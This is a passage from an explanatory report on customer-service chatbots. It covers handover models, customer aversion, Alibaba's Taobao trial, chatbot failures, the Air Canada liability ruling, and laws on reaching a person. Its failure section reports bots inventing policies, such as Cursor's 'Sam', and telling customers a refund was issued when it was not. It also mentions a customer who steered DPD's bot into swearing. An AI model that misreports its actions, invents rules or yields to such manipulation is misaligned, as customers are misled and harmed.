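Shumsky and Pinker also ask how to pay gatekeepers who know more than their employer about their own ability and the customer's problem. A bonus based only on how often gatekeepers refer customers doesn't always produce the best result, and the firm may also have to reward the number of customers they serve. Firms that judge a bot by its containment face a similar problem, because a team can meet a containment target by making human agents harder to reach.

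A gatekeeper's workload can also affect how often they refer customers. *Gatekeepers at Work* examines a maternity hospital where midwives with more patients gave fewer epidurals to mothers with simple needs and referred more of the complex cases to specialists. A bot can talk to any number of customers at once, so it has no such reason to refer more of them at busy times, but the people who take its referrals can still become overloaded.

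### Continue, transfer warm or transfer cold

Dada and colleagues built their gatekeeper model after interviewing BlackBeltHelp, a company that provides customer service for universities and colleges. In the model, a representative tries a list of solutions in a fixed order. If a student can't log in, for example, the representative might reset the password and then check whether the account is locked. Each attempt takes a known amount of time and has a known chance of working if the earlier ones have failed.

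After each failed attempt, the representative can try again or transfer the customer to an expert. In a warm transfer, the representative waits with the customer until an expert is free and then explains the problem, which takes more of the representative's time. A cold transfer takes more of the expert's time, because the expert has to start again.

Whether a warm or cold transfer is better depends on how busy the representatives and experts are. Suppose other callers are waiting, so each minute of the representative's time is worth $1 to the firm. A warm transfer takes 3 minutes, and a cold one adds $6 to the cost of the expert's work. If an expert is free, the warm transfer costs $3 and saves $6. If the representative has to wait 5 minutes for an expert, the warm transfer costs $8, so the cold one is cheaper. When no callers are waiting, the representative has little else to do, so a warm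 transfer is more likely to be worthwhile.

Simple rules for transferring customers do almost as well as a policy that covers every combination of failed attempts and queues, which could become very complicated. Dada and colleagues generated millions of random cases. In more than 95% of them, the best policy was for the bot to make a set number of attempts, depending on how busy the bot and human sides were, and then transfer the customer. When the model allowed up to six customers to wait, transferring as soon as three were waiting earned nearly as much as the best policy.

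Because a bot's time costs almost nothing, the bot in this model makes every attempt it can, then transfers the customer without briefing the representative. The model fixes how long the bot takes, so it can't show the benefit of giving up early. A language-model bot could also now write a summary for the representative, though this would help only if the representative reads it and doesn't ask the customer to start again.

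### Why a firm may keep its staff after adding a bot

Dada and colleagues compared twelve combinations of wages and bot costs. They look most closely at a firm with medium wages and a bot that is cheap to start with but expensive to improve. The best bot for this firm solves only about 30% of its contacts. The next table shows the firm's profit under different designs, in the model's own units.

| Design | Representatives | If a representative's first attempt fails | Profit |
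|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 3 | Transfer cold | 1.70 |
| Bot, no other change | 3 | Transfer cold | 2.40 |
| Bot, better service | 3 | Keep trying until solved | 2.70 |
| Bot, far fewer staff | 1 | Transfer cold | 2.76 |
| Bot, somewhat fewer staff and better service | 2 | Keep trying until solved | 2.82 |

Without a bot, the three representatives are so busy that it is more profitable for them to pass on every problem they can't solve at the first attempt. When the bot takes over some contacts, they have time to finish the harder problems themselves. Customers prefer this, so more of them use the service and the firm earns more. The best design cuts staff from three to two, but a firm that keeps all three earns only about 4% less. If dismissing and rehiring people is expensive, keeping all three could easily be the better choice.

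These numbers are illustrative, and other cases in the same comparison give very different results. If wages are low and the bot is expensive to build and improve, the best design has seven representatives and no bot. If wages are medium or high and the firm can cheaply train a bot to solve 90% of contacts, it needs no first-level representatives. Dada and colleagues thought the expensive bots more realistic when they wrote the paper, which a journal accepted in January 2025. Bots have improved a lot since, so the cases with few or no first-level representatives now deserve more weight. Even in those cases, experts handle every contact the bot can't resolve, and the model's staffing numbers don't include those experts.

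The number of representatives a firm needs depends heavily on how often its bot fails. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) treats each failure as a new arrival in the representatives' queue. Suppose a firm gets 100 calls an hour, and each failed call takes a representative 6 minutes. If the bot solves 60% of calls, the other 40 require 240 minutes of work an hour, which takes up all the time of four representatives. If the bot's success rate drops to 50%, perhaps because a product recall brings in unfamiliar questions, the work rises to 300 minutes. With four representatives, the queue then grows by 10 callers every hour.

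A firm can spend more on the bot's attempts when the queue is long, for example by using a more expensive model. Montanari and colleagues propose a method for doing this while learning from incoming contacts how often the bot solves each type of request and how long people take to handle the rest. They prove that the average loss per contact from not knowing these figures at the start becomes negligible as the number of contacts grows. However, they tested the method only on simulated data, and they assume that the bot's success rate rises in proportion to what the firm spends on it. They also ignore the time customers spend with a bot that fails.

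### When trying the bot first saves time

Customers have their own reasons to use a bot or avoid it. Someone who can either queue for a representative or try the bot first, and who only wants to finish quickly, should compare the expected times. Let

- s be the chance that the bot solves the problem
- t_b be the time the bot takes
- w be the wait for a representative
- t_h be the time the representative takes
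- r be the extra time needed to repeat everything after the bot fails

Going straight to a representative takes w + t_h. Trying the bot first takes t_b, and if the bot fails the customer also has to wait, repeat the story and deal with the representative. The expected time is therefore

t_b + (1 − s)(w + r + t_h)

This is shorter than w + t_h only if

s > (t_b + r) / (w + t_h + r)

If a customer spends 4 minutes with the bot and, when it fails, 10 minutes in the queue, 3 repeating the problem and 6 with the representative, the bot saves time on average only if it solves more than about 37% of its contacts. With a 1-minute queue, that threshold rises to 70%. A bot that solves half of its contacts would shorten the average call from 16 minutes to 13.5 when the queue is long, but lengthen it from 7 minutes to 9 when the queue is short. A firm that answers its phones quickly therefore needs a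 bot that solves a much larger share of contacts than a firm that keeps callers waiting.

The firm can lower the threshold without improving the bot's success rate. With a warm transfer, customers don't have to repeat their problem to the agent. The firm can also count time with the bot as time in the queue, so that customers the bot can't help don't start at the back. The next table gives the success rate the bot needs under each arrangement.

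| If the bot fails | 10-minute queue | 1-minute queue |
|---|---|---|
| Cold transfer, back of the queue | 37% | 70% |
| Warm transfer, back of the queue | 25% | 57% |
| Cold transfer, place kept | 20% | 67% |
| Warm transfer, place kept | 0% | 50% |

When the queue is long and both improvements are in place, trying the bot takes no extra time even if it always fails, because the customer would have spent those 4 minutes waiting anyway. When the queue is short, the bot still has to solve half of its contacts to avoid adding time on average.

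Giving up early helps as much as avoiding repetition. If the bot took 1 minute instead of 4 to detect that it couldn't help, the thresholds for a cold transfer to the back of the queue would fall from 37% and 70% to 25% and 57%.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the customer knows at once when the bot has failed. A customer who believes the bot's false promise of a refund has to start again days later.

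### Why customers avoid bots that would save them time

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent contact with either a bot or a representative. Between 77% and 79% of the bot users had waited less than a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who dealt with representatives. But the bots solved only 34% to 42% of the problems, while the representatives solved 79% to 87%. The bots' success rates were close to the 37% threshold in the example above, so customers who insisted on a person may have been making a sensible choice. The survey predates the best current bots.

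Kagan and colleagues ran online experiments to test whether people also avoid bots that would save them time. Participants made 33 choices between a person and a bot. The person always solved the problem, but only after a wait. The bot was available immediately but could fail, and then the participant also had to queue for a person. Participants knew the bot's chance of success, which ranged from 25% to 75%, and the length of each stage, typically 20 or 40 seconds. They later had to sit through three of their choices in real time, which gave them a reason to choose carefully. Someone who cared only about the expected time would have chosen the bot in half of the choices.

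Participants chose it less often than that, mostly because of the two-stage process. In one version, Kagan and colleagues removed every mention of bots and people and made the length of each stage certain. Participants still chose the two-stage option only about 40% of the time. They evidently disliked being passed on, even when they knew how long it would take. When the second stage was uncertain, they chose it even less often. Kagan and colleagues call this combined reluctance gatekeeper aversion.

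The word "chatbot" had a smaller effect. Labelling the options as a bot and a live representative made no clear difference when the waits were shorter, but it put more people off the bot when they were longer. In separate tests where the bot and the person performed equally well, participants showed no preference, with 57 of 113 choosing the bot in one test and 51 of 100 in another. If performance matters more than the label, customers should become more willing to use bots as the bots solve more problems and transfer fewer people.

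This conclusion may be too optimistic, because the participants had no real problem to solve and mostly pressed keys instead of talking to anyone. When research assistants played the representatives in a live chat, the share of choices going to the bot fell by 7 percentage points. Kagan and colleagues also cite work by Castelo and three co-authors, who found that customers dislike service bots because they think firms use them to save money at the customer's expense. The participants were paid to wait, so they had no reason to see the bot that way.

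Telling people how long each option takes on average brought their choices closer to what those averages favored. With the longer waits, it raised the bot's share by up to 20 percentage points. With the shorter waits, admitting the bot's limits helped more. When the bot was the faster option, people chose a bot that admitted it couldn't solve a problem 5 to 10 percentage points more often than one that always offered a solution, right or wrong.

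Kagan and colleagues then used these results to simulate a call centre. When customers whom the bot had failed waited 10% less than those who had gone straight to the queue, more people were willing to try the bot first. The largest saving in staffing costs was between 11.5% and 14.7%, depending on how good the bot was. Adding the information about waiting times and the bot's limits raised the largest saving to 19.7%. Moderately busy centres saved the most, because customers already choose a person when the queue is very short and the bot when it is very long.

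*Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the journal version of this work, warns that firms can choose the wrong levels of technology and staffing if they overlook these aversions. Where the law allows it, a firm could make all customers start with the bot, but they would still dislike being transferred.

### What happened when Alibaba's bot handed over

The best evidence on handovers with real customers comes from the trial on Alibaba's Taobao platform. Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats by 647 representatives in August 2024. For the first two weeks, no representative used the bot. From 15 to 31 August, a randomly selected 302 supervised it while continuing their other chats, and the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. Only 5.8% of the chats were eligible for the bot.

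The bot identified the customer's problem from the order and earlier chats, asked questions, and followed the same written procedures as the staff. One monitoring program looked for signs of frustration, and another checked whether the request had gone beyond what the bot could handle. Either program could trigger a transfer to the supervising representative, who could also step in at any time. The representative took over the same chat and could see the earlier messages, so these transfers were warmer than the cold ones that Dada and colleagues assume.

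In one example, a customer paid 653 for a product and got only 598 back. The bot apologised, but when the customer sent a screenshot of the refund, it replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. A representative then took over, found that the customer had left a service fee out of the claim, and refunded the rest.

Bot-eligible chats were about 15% shorter in the group with the bot, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The effect on repeat contacts is less clear. Wang and colleagues' main analysis, which uses daily averages for each representative, shows an increase of 2.3 percentage points that could be due to chance. A check using hourly averages shows an increase of 2.5 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

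To see how the result depended on the handover, Wang and colleagues matched each of 11,069 bot-started chats with a similar chat from the group without the bot. The table shows how the bot's chats differed from their matches.

| What happened | Share of bot chats | Length of chat | Repeat contacts within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
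| Program detected a request beyond the bot's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Representative stepped in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.52 |
| Program detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

The changes in length given here differ from the paper's percentages because the paper reports logarithmic differences as if they were percentages. The two are close for small changes, but a 48% reduction appears in the paper as 64.6%.

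The handover worked well when the only problem was that the bot could not handle the request. These chats took longer, but customers rated them as highly as chats with a person and were no more likely to contact the firm again. Letting a bot attempt a request it may not be able to finish therefore need not lower the quality of the result, if the firm notices the problem in time and has a representative ready to take over.

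The fall of 0.86 points in ratings for chats without any escalation is more puzzling, because these chats took about half as long as their matches and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the way the bot communicated. That would fit the refund example, in which the bot apologised before it had identified what the customer was asking. Or some customers may have given up on their problem, which would lower ratings without causing repeat contacts. Because none of these customers were transferred, gatekeeper aversion can't be the whole reason people prefer a person, and a bot that solves more problems may still leave customers less satisfied.

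Only 17% of the chats in the study have a rating, although customers rated the two groups of representatives about equally often. The comparison by type of escalation also has a weakness that random assignment can't fix. Wang and colleagues matched chats on how they began, including the customer's first message, but the type of escalation depends on what happened later. A chat that made a customer angry with the bot might also have gone worse than average with a person. The 6-point rise in repeat contacts may therefore partly reflect harder problems.

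Alibaba developed this bot in May 2024, and scores on benchmarks such as τ-bench have risen sharply since. A current bot would probably reach its limits in far fewer than 44% of these chats. But it could also take on many of the requests that Alibaba kept from this one, and those would bring harder cases and new failures. The shares in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often a bot hands over today, though the problem of rescuing an angry customer probably hasn't changed as much.

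### Why the late handovers went badly

The program that detected frustration usually triggered an escalation late in the chat, after the customer's mood had become much worse. Escalations that representatives started and those for technical reasons came much earlier, when customers were only moderately annoyed.

Representatives also did less in the late handovers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. Based on the transcripts, a language model rated them as proactive, for example explaining things or following up without being asked, in 44% of these chats and 58% of the technical ones. They were also slightly less likely to ask useful questions or offer a specific solution, but showed about the same empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that representatives put in less effort because they thought the chat was beyond saving.

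That explanation is plausible, but the difference in effort is small, at about 11% fewer messages, and the bot may have already asked some of the questions. Pay may have mattered too. Representatives earned a quality bonus on ordinary chats, but Wang and colleagues describe the pay for bot-eligible chats as based only on volume, which gives a representative little financial reason to spend ten minutes calming an angry customer. This incentive would apply to every kind of escalation, so it can't explain why the emotional ones went worse, but it may have made all of them worse.

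Other research also suggests that AI does badly after something has gone wrong. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a randomised field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas on AI in online chats. According to Wang and colleagues, the experiment found that AI assistance sped up replies and improved customers' mood in some chats, but performed poorly when customers needed help recovering from an earlier service failure.

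The chats in which representatives stepped in on their own initiative suggest that earlier handovers work better. These chats were only 10% longer than their matches, and repeat contacts may even have fallen. But the representatives chose which chats to enter, and may have picked the ones they could rescue. A stronger test, which Wang and colleagues didn't run, would randomly hand over some chats as soon as the program detected a first sign of trouble and others a few messages later.

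Handing over at the first sign of annoyance would also waste representatives' time. They would spend several minutes on each mildly annoyed customer, some of whom would have got their answer in the bot's next message. The right moment depends on how busy the representatives are, as it does in the model by Dada and colleagues. An unnecessary handover does very little harm when representatives have time to spare. But if the queue is long, the customer may get a solution sooner by staying with the bot, and a handover may just make a frustrated customer wait.

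### Better service in the chats the bot never touched

The bot also affected the other 94% of chats, which people handled from start to finish. Representatives who supervised the bot finished these chats about 2% faster than the comparison group and received ratings 0.09 points higher. They switched to other chats less often and were away from each customer for about 6 fewer seconds. They had as many chats open at once as before, but the bot typed the replies in some of them, which left the representatives more attention for the rest.

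A gain of 0.09 points is small, but it applies to most chats. Weighted by the number of chats, it raises the average rating by about 0.09 points, while the drop in bot-eligible chats lowers it by only about 0.02. The measured average across all chats rose by 0.06 points, which could be due to chance, and chats were about 3% shorter overall. This fits Dada and colleagues' prediction that a bot can improve the service people give, although Alibaba's gain came from closer attention, not a new transfer policy.

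The trial doesn't show whether Alibaba could have managed with fewer people. A representative supervised every bot chat, and a 3% reduction in the average length of a chat would not by itself justify large staff cuts. A bot that handled a larger share of chats without constant supervision would save more time, but when it failed, the representative who took over would not have been following the conversation.

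A firm could give the supervision to full-time specialists. They might notice frustration sooner and step in earlier, which was the weakest part of Alibaba's process. But Wang and colleagues point out that specialists would spend their days with customers the bot had disappointed, and might gradually lose the skills they need to take over. The firm would also lose the improvement in ordinary chats, which came from representatives who did both jobs. The study's seventeen days were too short to measure burnout or a loss of skill, and Alibaba gave the bot to all its representatives on 1 September, which left no comparison group for a longer study.

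## How service bots fail and who is liable

Alibaba could step in when a chat was failing only if a program or a representative noticed the problem. Some of the most harmful mistakes show no such signs. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer traveling after a death in the family that the airline would refund part of a full-price fare after the trip. The customer relied on this and booked, and a tribunal later ordered the airline to pay.

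Firms are generally liable for what their bots tell customers, and new laws in Spain and California will require many firms to connect customers to a person on request. These rules do little to explain why automation has been slow so far. Firms were already responsible for what their human representatives said, and the deadlines in the new laws fall at the end of 2026 and the start of 2027.

### Six kinds of failure

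| Failure | Usual cause | When the customer finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The bot invents a rule | The language model writes a plausible answer that no document supports | Later, if at all |
| The bot repeats a wrong or outdated rule | The firm's own documents disagree | Later, if at all |
| The bot can't do what the customer needs | It has no access to the account or no authority to act | At once |
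| The bot claims to have done something it hasn't | Nothing checks its words against the firm's records | When the refund or parcel doesn't arrive |
| The customer can't get past the bot | The firm offers no route to a person, or the bot doesn't recognise the request for one | At once |
| The customer talks the bot into abuse or a concession | The model reads the firm's instructions and the customer's messages as one text | At once, though the firm may not know |

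In April 2025, Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, began logging users out when they switched devices. One user wrote to customer support and got a reply from a bot called "Sam", which, eWeek reports, described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such policy. According to Fortune, the story spread quickly among developers, some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, and cofounder Michael Truell acknowledged the mistake on Reddit. The company's documents probably didn't cover the new fault, and the model made up an explanation that a software company might plausibly give.

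The evidence in the Air Canada case fits a conflict between documents better than another invented policy, although people often describe it as one. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, reproduces part of the bot's answer. It said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the bot worked. But the chat took place on 11 November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the airline told the customer that it had noted the problem so that it could update the bot. If the bot was repeating a prewritten reply, someone had to keep that reply consistent with the linked page, and a better language model would not have helped.

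A bot without access to the right records may give accurate answers and still leave most customers without help. Charlie, the bot used by Canada's tax authority, the Canada Revenue Agency, gives only general information and can't deal with questions about a taxpayer's own account, according to the Auditor General of Canada's audit *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). About 80% of the agency's calls concern such accounts, according to its *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025). General instructions could settle some of them, since 45% of the account questions in the auditors' sample were about using the online portal. For the rest, the bot would first need to check the caller's identity, which took representatives five minutes on average, or two when the agency sent a code to the caller's phone.

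Almost half of the airline and retail failures in Advani's study were false claims that an action had been completed. These happen because a language model produces its message to the customer separately from its instruction to the firm's software. It can write "I've issued your refund" without sending the instruction, or after the software has rejected it, and the customer sees only the message.

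Customers may be unable to reach a person because the organization chose not to offer one, however good its software is. In fiscal year 2024–25 the Canada Revenue Agency sent 8.6 million calls, 27% of all those it received, to automated services without offering a representative, up from 1.4 million the year before. The average wait for a representative doubled from 15 minutes to 31 over the same period, so the agency was probably diverting calls it didn't have the staff to answer. The automated services were recorded menus, not language models, but a chatbot can trap people in the same way. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls the result "chatbot purgatory" and considers it especially harmful to people with disputed transactions or debts.

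The best-known case of a customer steering a bot happened in January 2024, when a man looking for a missing parcel got the parcel company DPD's chatbot to swear and write a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the service. Swearing embarrasses a firm, but a bot that can issue refunds could also give away money to a persistent customer. Firms can limit such losses by using ordinary software to set a fixed cap on refunds, which applies whatever the customer types.

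### Errors that nobody notices

A silent error is a wrong answer or action that neither the bot nor the customer detects during the contact. In the Air Canada case, for example, the customer, Jake Moffatt, applied for the reduced fare six days after the chat. The airline did not admit that the bot had used "misleading words" until February, after Moffatt had taken both flights.

When a bot visibly fails, the customer loses some time but can ask for a person, and the firm's logs may show a transfer. An error that neither the customer nor the bot notices won't trigger a handover that depends on the customer's frustration or on the bot recognising its limits. The customer leaves satisfied, so the contact counts towards containment and, under a definition like Intercom's, as resolved. If the customer discovers the mistake a month later and contacts the firm again, that contact falls outside the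 usual seven-day window for counting repeat contacts.

Suppose two bots each take 1,000 contacts. The cautious bot solves 850 and passes the other 150 to people. The confident bot solves 900, passes on 20, and gives 80 customers a wrong answer that they believe. The confident bot has the higher resolution rate and contains 98% of contacts, compared with 85% for the cautious one. It may well be the better choice for questions about opening hours. The firm would probably prefer the cautious bot for questions about tax or non-refundable fares, even though the confident bot would score higher on the firm's usual measures.

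Finding silent errors takes deliberate checking. The CRA replaced its scripted chatbot, Charlie, with a language-model version in November 2025. Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025) reports that the agency measured about 90% accuracy before release. The agency added that it could not tell exactly how many live answers were correct without reviewing every transcript. However, it could estimate the rate to within about two percentage points by checking 1,000 randomly chosen answers.

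A random sample is much worse at finding a particular mistake. If a bot has one rule wrong, and customers ask about that rule in one contact out of 1,000, a reviewer who reads 500 contacts has a 39% chance of seeing the mistake. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 contacts. At a firm with 100,000 contacts a month, 100 customers get the wrong rule each month. The firm would find the mistake sooner by writing test questions for each of its rules and asking the bot all of them after every change.

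### One mistake, thousands of customers

A bot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, while a representative who misremembers a rule misinforms only the people they speak to. Between 23 February and 30 April 2026, Charlie took more than 657,000 questions in 445,000 chats, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). If the bot was right 90% of the time, as in the earlier tests, it gave about 66,000 wrong answers in those 67 days, or nearly 1,000 a day.

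The true number may be lower. Canada.ca (2025) reports that another Canadian government service, which answers questions from official web pages, improved from 94% accuracy in mid-2025 to 96.7% in a trial that ended in January 2026. Experts checked 30% of the questions across its three trials. At 96.7% accuracy, Charlie would still have given about 22,000 wrong answers.

Once a firm has found a bot's mistake, it can correct the answer for everyone, search the transcripts for customers who received the wrong one, and contact them. Correcting representatives takes longer. The auditors found that the CRA spent more than 130,000 hours in a year evaluating its representatives' calls but only 2,200 hours on the coaching, feedback or training that followed, less than half an hour per representative. When an evaluator found that a caller had received wrong information, nobody corrected it with the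 caller. A bot's errors do more damage than a representative's while they go unnoticed, but a firm that looks for them can correct them more completely.

Bots can also repeat mistakes made by staff. Anatoliy Gruzd, who holds a research chair in privacy-preserving digital technologies, warned in The Anchor that if human employees give wrong answers, the machine will copy or amplify them. This risk is serious for a bot that learns from old transcripts, but smaller for one that answers from the agency's published rules.

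### How often representatives are wrong

The CRA audit is one of the few sources that measure both people and bots at the same organisation. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls posing as members of the public with general tax questions. They also assessed a sample of recorded calls from real taxpayers. The table shows the share of representatives' answers that were accurate.

| | Individual taxes | Benefits | Business taxes |
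|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, auditors' calls | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| General questions, recorded calls | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Account questions, recorded calls | 93% | 98% | 71% |

The agency objected to the attention the 17% figure received. It pointed out that the figure rests on 50 calls, and that its own reviewers, who check more than 100,000 recordings a year, find representatives accurate 92% of the time. Most of those recordings are presumably of calls about accounts, and the auditors also found high accuracy on individuals' account calls. But the agency's reviewers overrated completeness. In one sample of business-tax calls, they rated every call accurate and complete, while the auditors judged 90% accurate and only 50% complete.

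The auditors asked the old, scripted Charlie six questions, and it got two right. Publicly available AI tools got five right. Six questions are too few for a firm conclusion about any of them. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that the agency's internal testing had at one point put Charlie's accuracy at 70%. A bot that accurate would still get two or fewer of six questions right in about one test in fourteen.

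Even so, a current bot probably answers general tax questions more accurately than the CRA's representatives do. The new Charlie's 90% comes from different questions, but it is far above 17%, or even 50%. Accuracy is therefore a poor reason to keep people answering those calls. Account questions are different, because the representatives got most of them right and the version of Charlie that the auditors tested could not answer them at all.

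The way human representatives are paid and appraised helps explain why they do badly on general questions. Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of a CRA representative's performance score, while handling time and keeping to the schedule made up 45%.

### Why Air Canada lost

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated Moffatt's case as one of negligent misrepresentation. This is a long-established legal claim that doesn't depend on AI. Moffatt had to prove five things, and the tribunal accepted all of them:

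1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The statement was misleading, since the airline did not accept applications after travel.
3. The airline was negligent, because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure that the bot was accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the bot. A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't.
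5. Moffatt lost money as a result, having decided to fly at short notice in the belief that the discount would follow.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that a "remarkable submission". It found that the bot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link to the correct policy. The tribunal said Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one page of its site against another.

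The award was C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The damages seem to be C$10 too low, because the two fares that the decision lists add up to C$1,640.36 and not the C$1,630.36 used in the calculation. People make silent errors too.)

The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, has limited legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. In a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially, but expects it to be the first of many. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms without providing a copy of them and offering no evidence about the bot.

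A better-prepared firm might have a stronger defense, because negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection. The case leaves open whether thorough testing counts as reasonable care when the bot still gives a wrong answer, and whether a warning above the chat window would make it unreasonable for a customer to rely on the bot. If courts accepted such warnings, firms could avoid much of their liability by posting one, and customers would have to check every answer.

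A single claim of this size hardly matters to an airline. If a bot gave the same wrong answer to 1,000 customers and each lost as much as Moffatt, the total would be about C$650,000. Most of those customers would probably never file a claim, since Moffatt waited fifteen months from the chat to the ruling.

### The right to reach a person

Liability compensates customers after a bot has misled them. Several legislatures instead guarantee customers a way to reach a person. The table gives the legal position as of 5 December 2026.

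| | Spain, Law 10/2025 | California, AB 1609 | US Congress, S. 2495 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force, with time to adapt until 28 December 2026 | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Proposed, not law |
| Who it covers | Basic services such as energy and transport, and other large firms | Private firms with over $500 million in annual revenue | Businesses that use AI to communicate with customers |
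| Access to a person | On request at any point, with a three-minute target for 95% of requests | Good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes, or an appointment | Immediate transfer to a person in the United States |
| Disclosure of a bot | No specific rule in the articles on access | Required if a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human | Required at the start of every contact |

Spain's law is the stricter of the two enacted. The text in BOE (2025), the official gazette, bars firms from using answering machines or similar systems as their only customer-service channel. Bots must offer customers a human representative throughout the conversation. Customers who are unhappy with the representative can ask for a supervisor, and the firm may not cut them off because the wait is long. A phone call counts as answered only if the caller can explain the problem and ask for a person,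 so a firm can't meet the three-minute target by having a recording pick up.

Outside the basic services, the Spanish law applies to firms with at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover or more than €43 million in assets. Banks and telecoms companies follow the rules for their own industries first. Firms must prove that they comply, which makes the law harder to evade than if customers had to prove a violation. The three-minute target is badly drafted because it requires firms to attend to 95% of requests "on average" within three minutes, which leaves it unclear whether the limit applies to each request or to their average. According to KPMG (2026), firms have twelve months to adapt from 28 December 2025, when the law came into force.

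Legislators softened California's law before passing it. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), an early version required human help within 5 minutes. Later versions raised this to 15 minutes, then required only a good-faith effort and added the option of an appointment, which must be within one business day according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The business group CalChamber had objected in a coalition letter (2026) that the bill covered unpaid services and was unclear about customers temporarily outside the state. The final text excludes services with a free option and uses the address on the customer's account to determine who is covered.

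The law also applies only during regular business hours, so a firm can run its bot without human staff at night. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the June version, explains that customers could not sue under it. A firm would meet the good-faith standard by using commercially reasonable methods intended to comply, so a prosecutor would have trouble penalising it for an occasional long wait.

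A 2018 California law made it illegal to use a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. The new law covers customer service directly and does not require proof of intent to deceive. Informing customers that they are talking to a bot does not help them identify which of its answers are wrong.

Federal rules are still only proposals. The Senate bill (U.S. Congress) would require businesses to certify every year whether they had complied, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the rules. It would also penalise companies that move call-centre work abroad. A House bill contains similar duties to disclose AI and offer a transfer (congress.wiki, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*). In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, the consumer advocate Elliott (2026) criticised the federal government in August for lagging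 behind the states.

Financial services already have some rules of their own. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned banks, without creating any new duty, that they could breach existing law if a chatbot gives wrong information or fails to recognise that a customer is disputing a charge. A European Union directive of the same year goes further. It lets customers buying financial services online or by phone ask for a person before they sign, if the firm uses online tools such as chatbots. Member states had to apply this from June 2026. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. The European Commission has also asked, in a non-binding public consultation, whether consumers should be able to get past a bot in other industries.

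### How much the rules hold back automation

The timing suggests that the new laws have had little effect so far. In Gartner's surveys, few firms had cut staff because of AI even before Spain's law came into force, and the share barely changed over the next year. Some firms may have delayed automation because they expected stricter rules, but most firms are outside Spain and California.

Ordinary liability predates chatbots and also covers mistakes by human representatives. If a representative had given Moffatt the same wrong information by phone, the airline could have faced the same claim. But a bot may give the same wrong answer to many more customers. Customers can also prove the mistake more easily with a transcript or, as in Moffatt's case, a screenshot.

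Fear of costly errors probably affects which tasks firms give to bots more than whether they use them. A firm can prevent wrong refunds by not letting its bot issue any. A customer who wants a refund then sees that the bot can't help and goes to a representative, whereas a wrong refund might go unnoticed. This is safer, but people still do the work. Banks and insurers have the strongest reason to limit their bots this way, because the law prescribes steps that the bots in CXBench often skipped.

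The effect of a right to reach a person depends on how many customers use it, since the right doesn't limit how many contacts a bot may handle. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a survey in which 81% of 594 consumers said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. If four in five customers did that, most automation of phone service would fail. But in experiments by Kagan and colleagues, people showed no preference for a person when the bot performed equally well, so requests for a person should fall as bots improve.

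The permitted wait for a representative also affects whether trying the bot first saves time. The customer in the earlier example would spend 4 minutes with a bot and, if it failed, 3 minutes repeating the problem and 6 with a representative. If the wait for a representative is 15 minutes, as California allows, trying the bot first saves time on average when it solves more than 29% of problems. With a wait of 3 minutes, as in Spain, the bot has to solve more than 58%. A mediocre bot could therefore keep many of its users in California but would lose them in Spain, while a good bot would keep them in both.

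PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that the software companies Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building the handover to a person into their AI services, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. These changes make the transfer easy to provide, but a firm using the software still has to employ somebody to take over the conversation.

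That requirement will matter more as bots improve. A firm whose bot resolves half of its contacts needs many representatives with or without a law. If the bot resolved 99%, the firm might prefer to employ none and keep a small team only because of the law.

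## What it costs to automate a call

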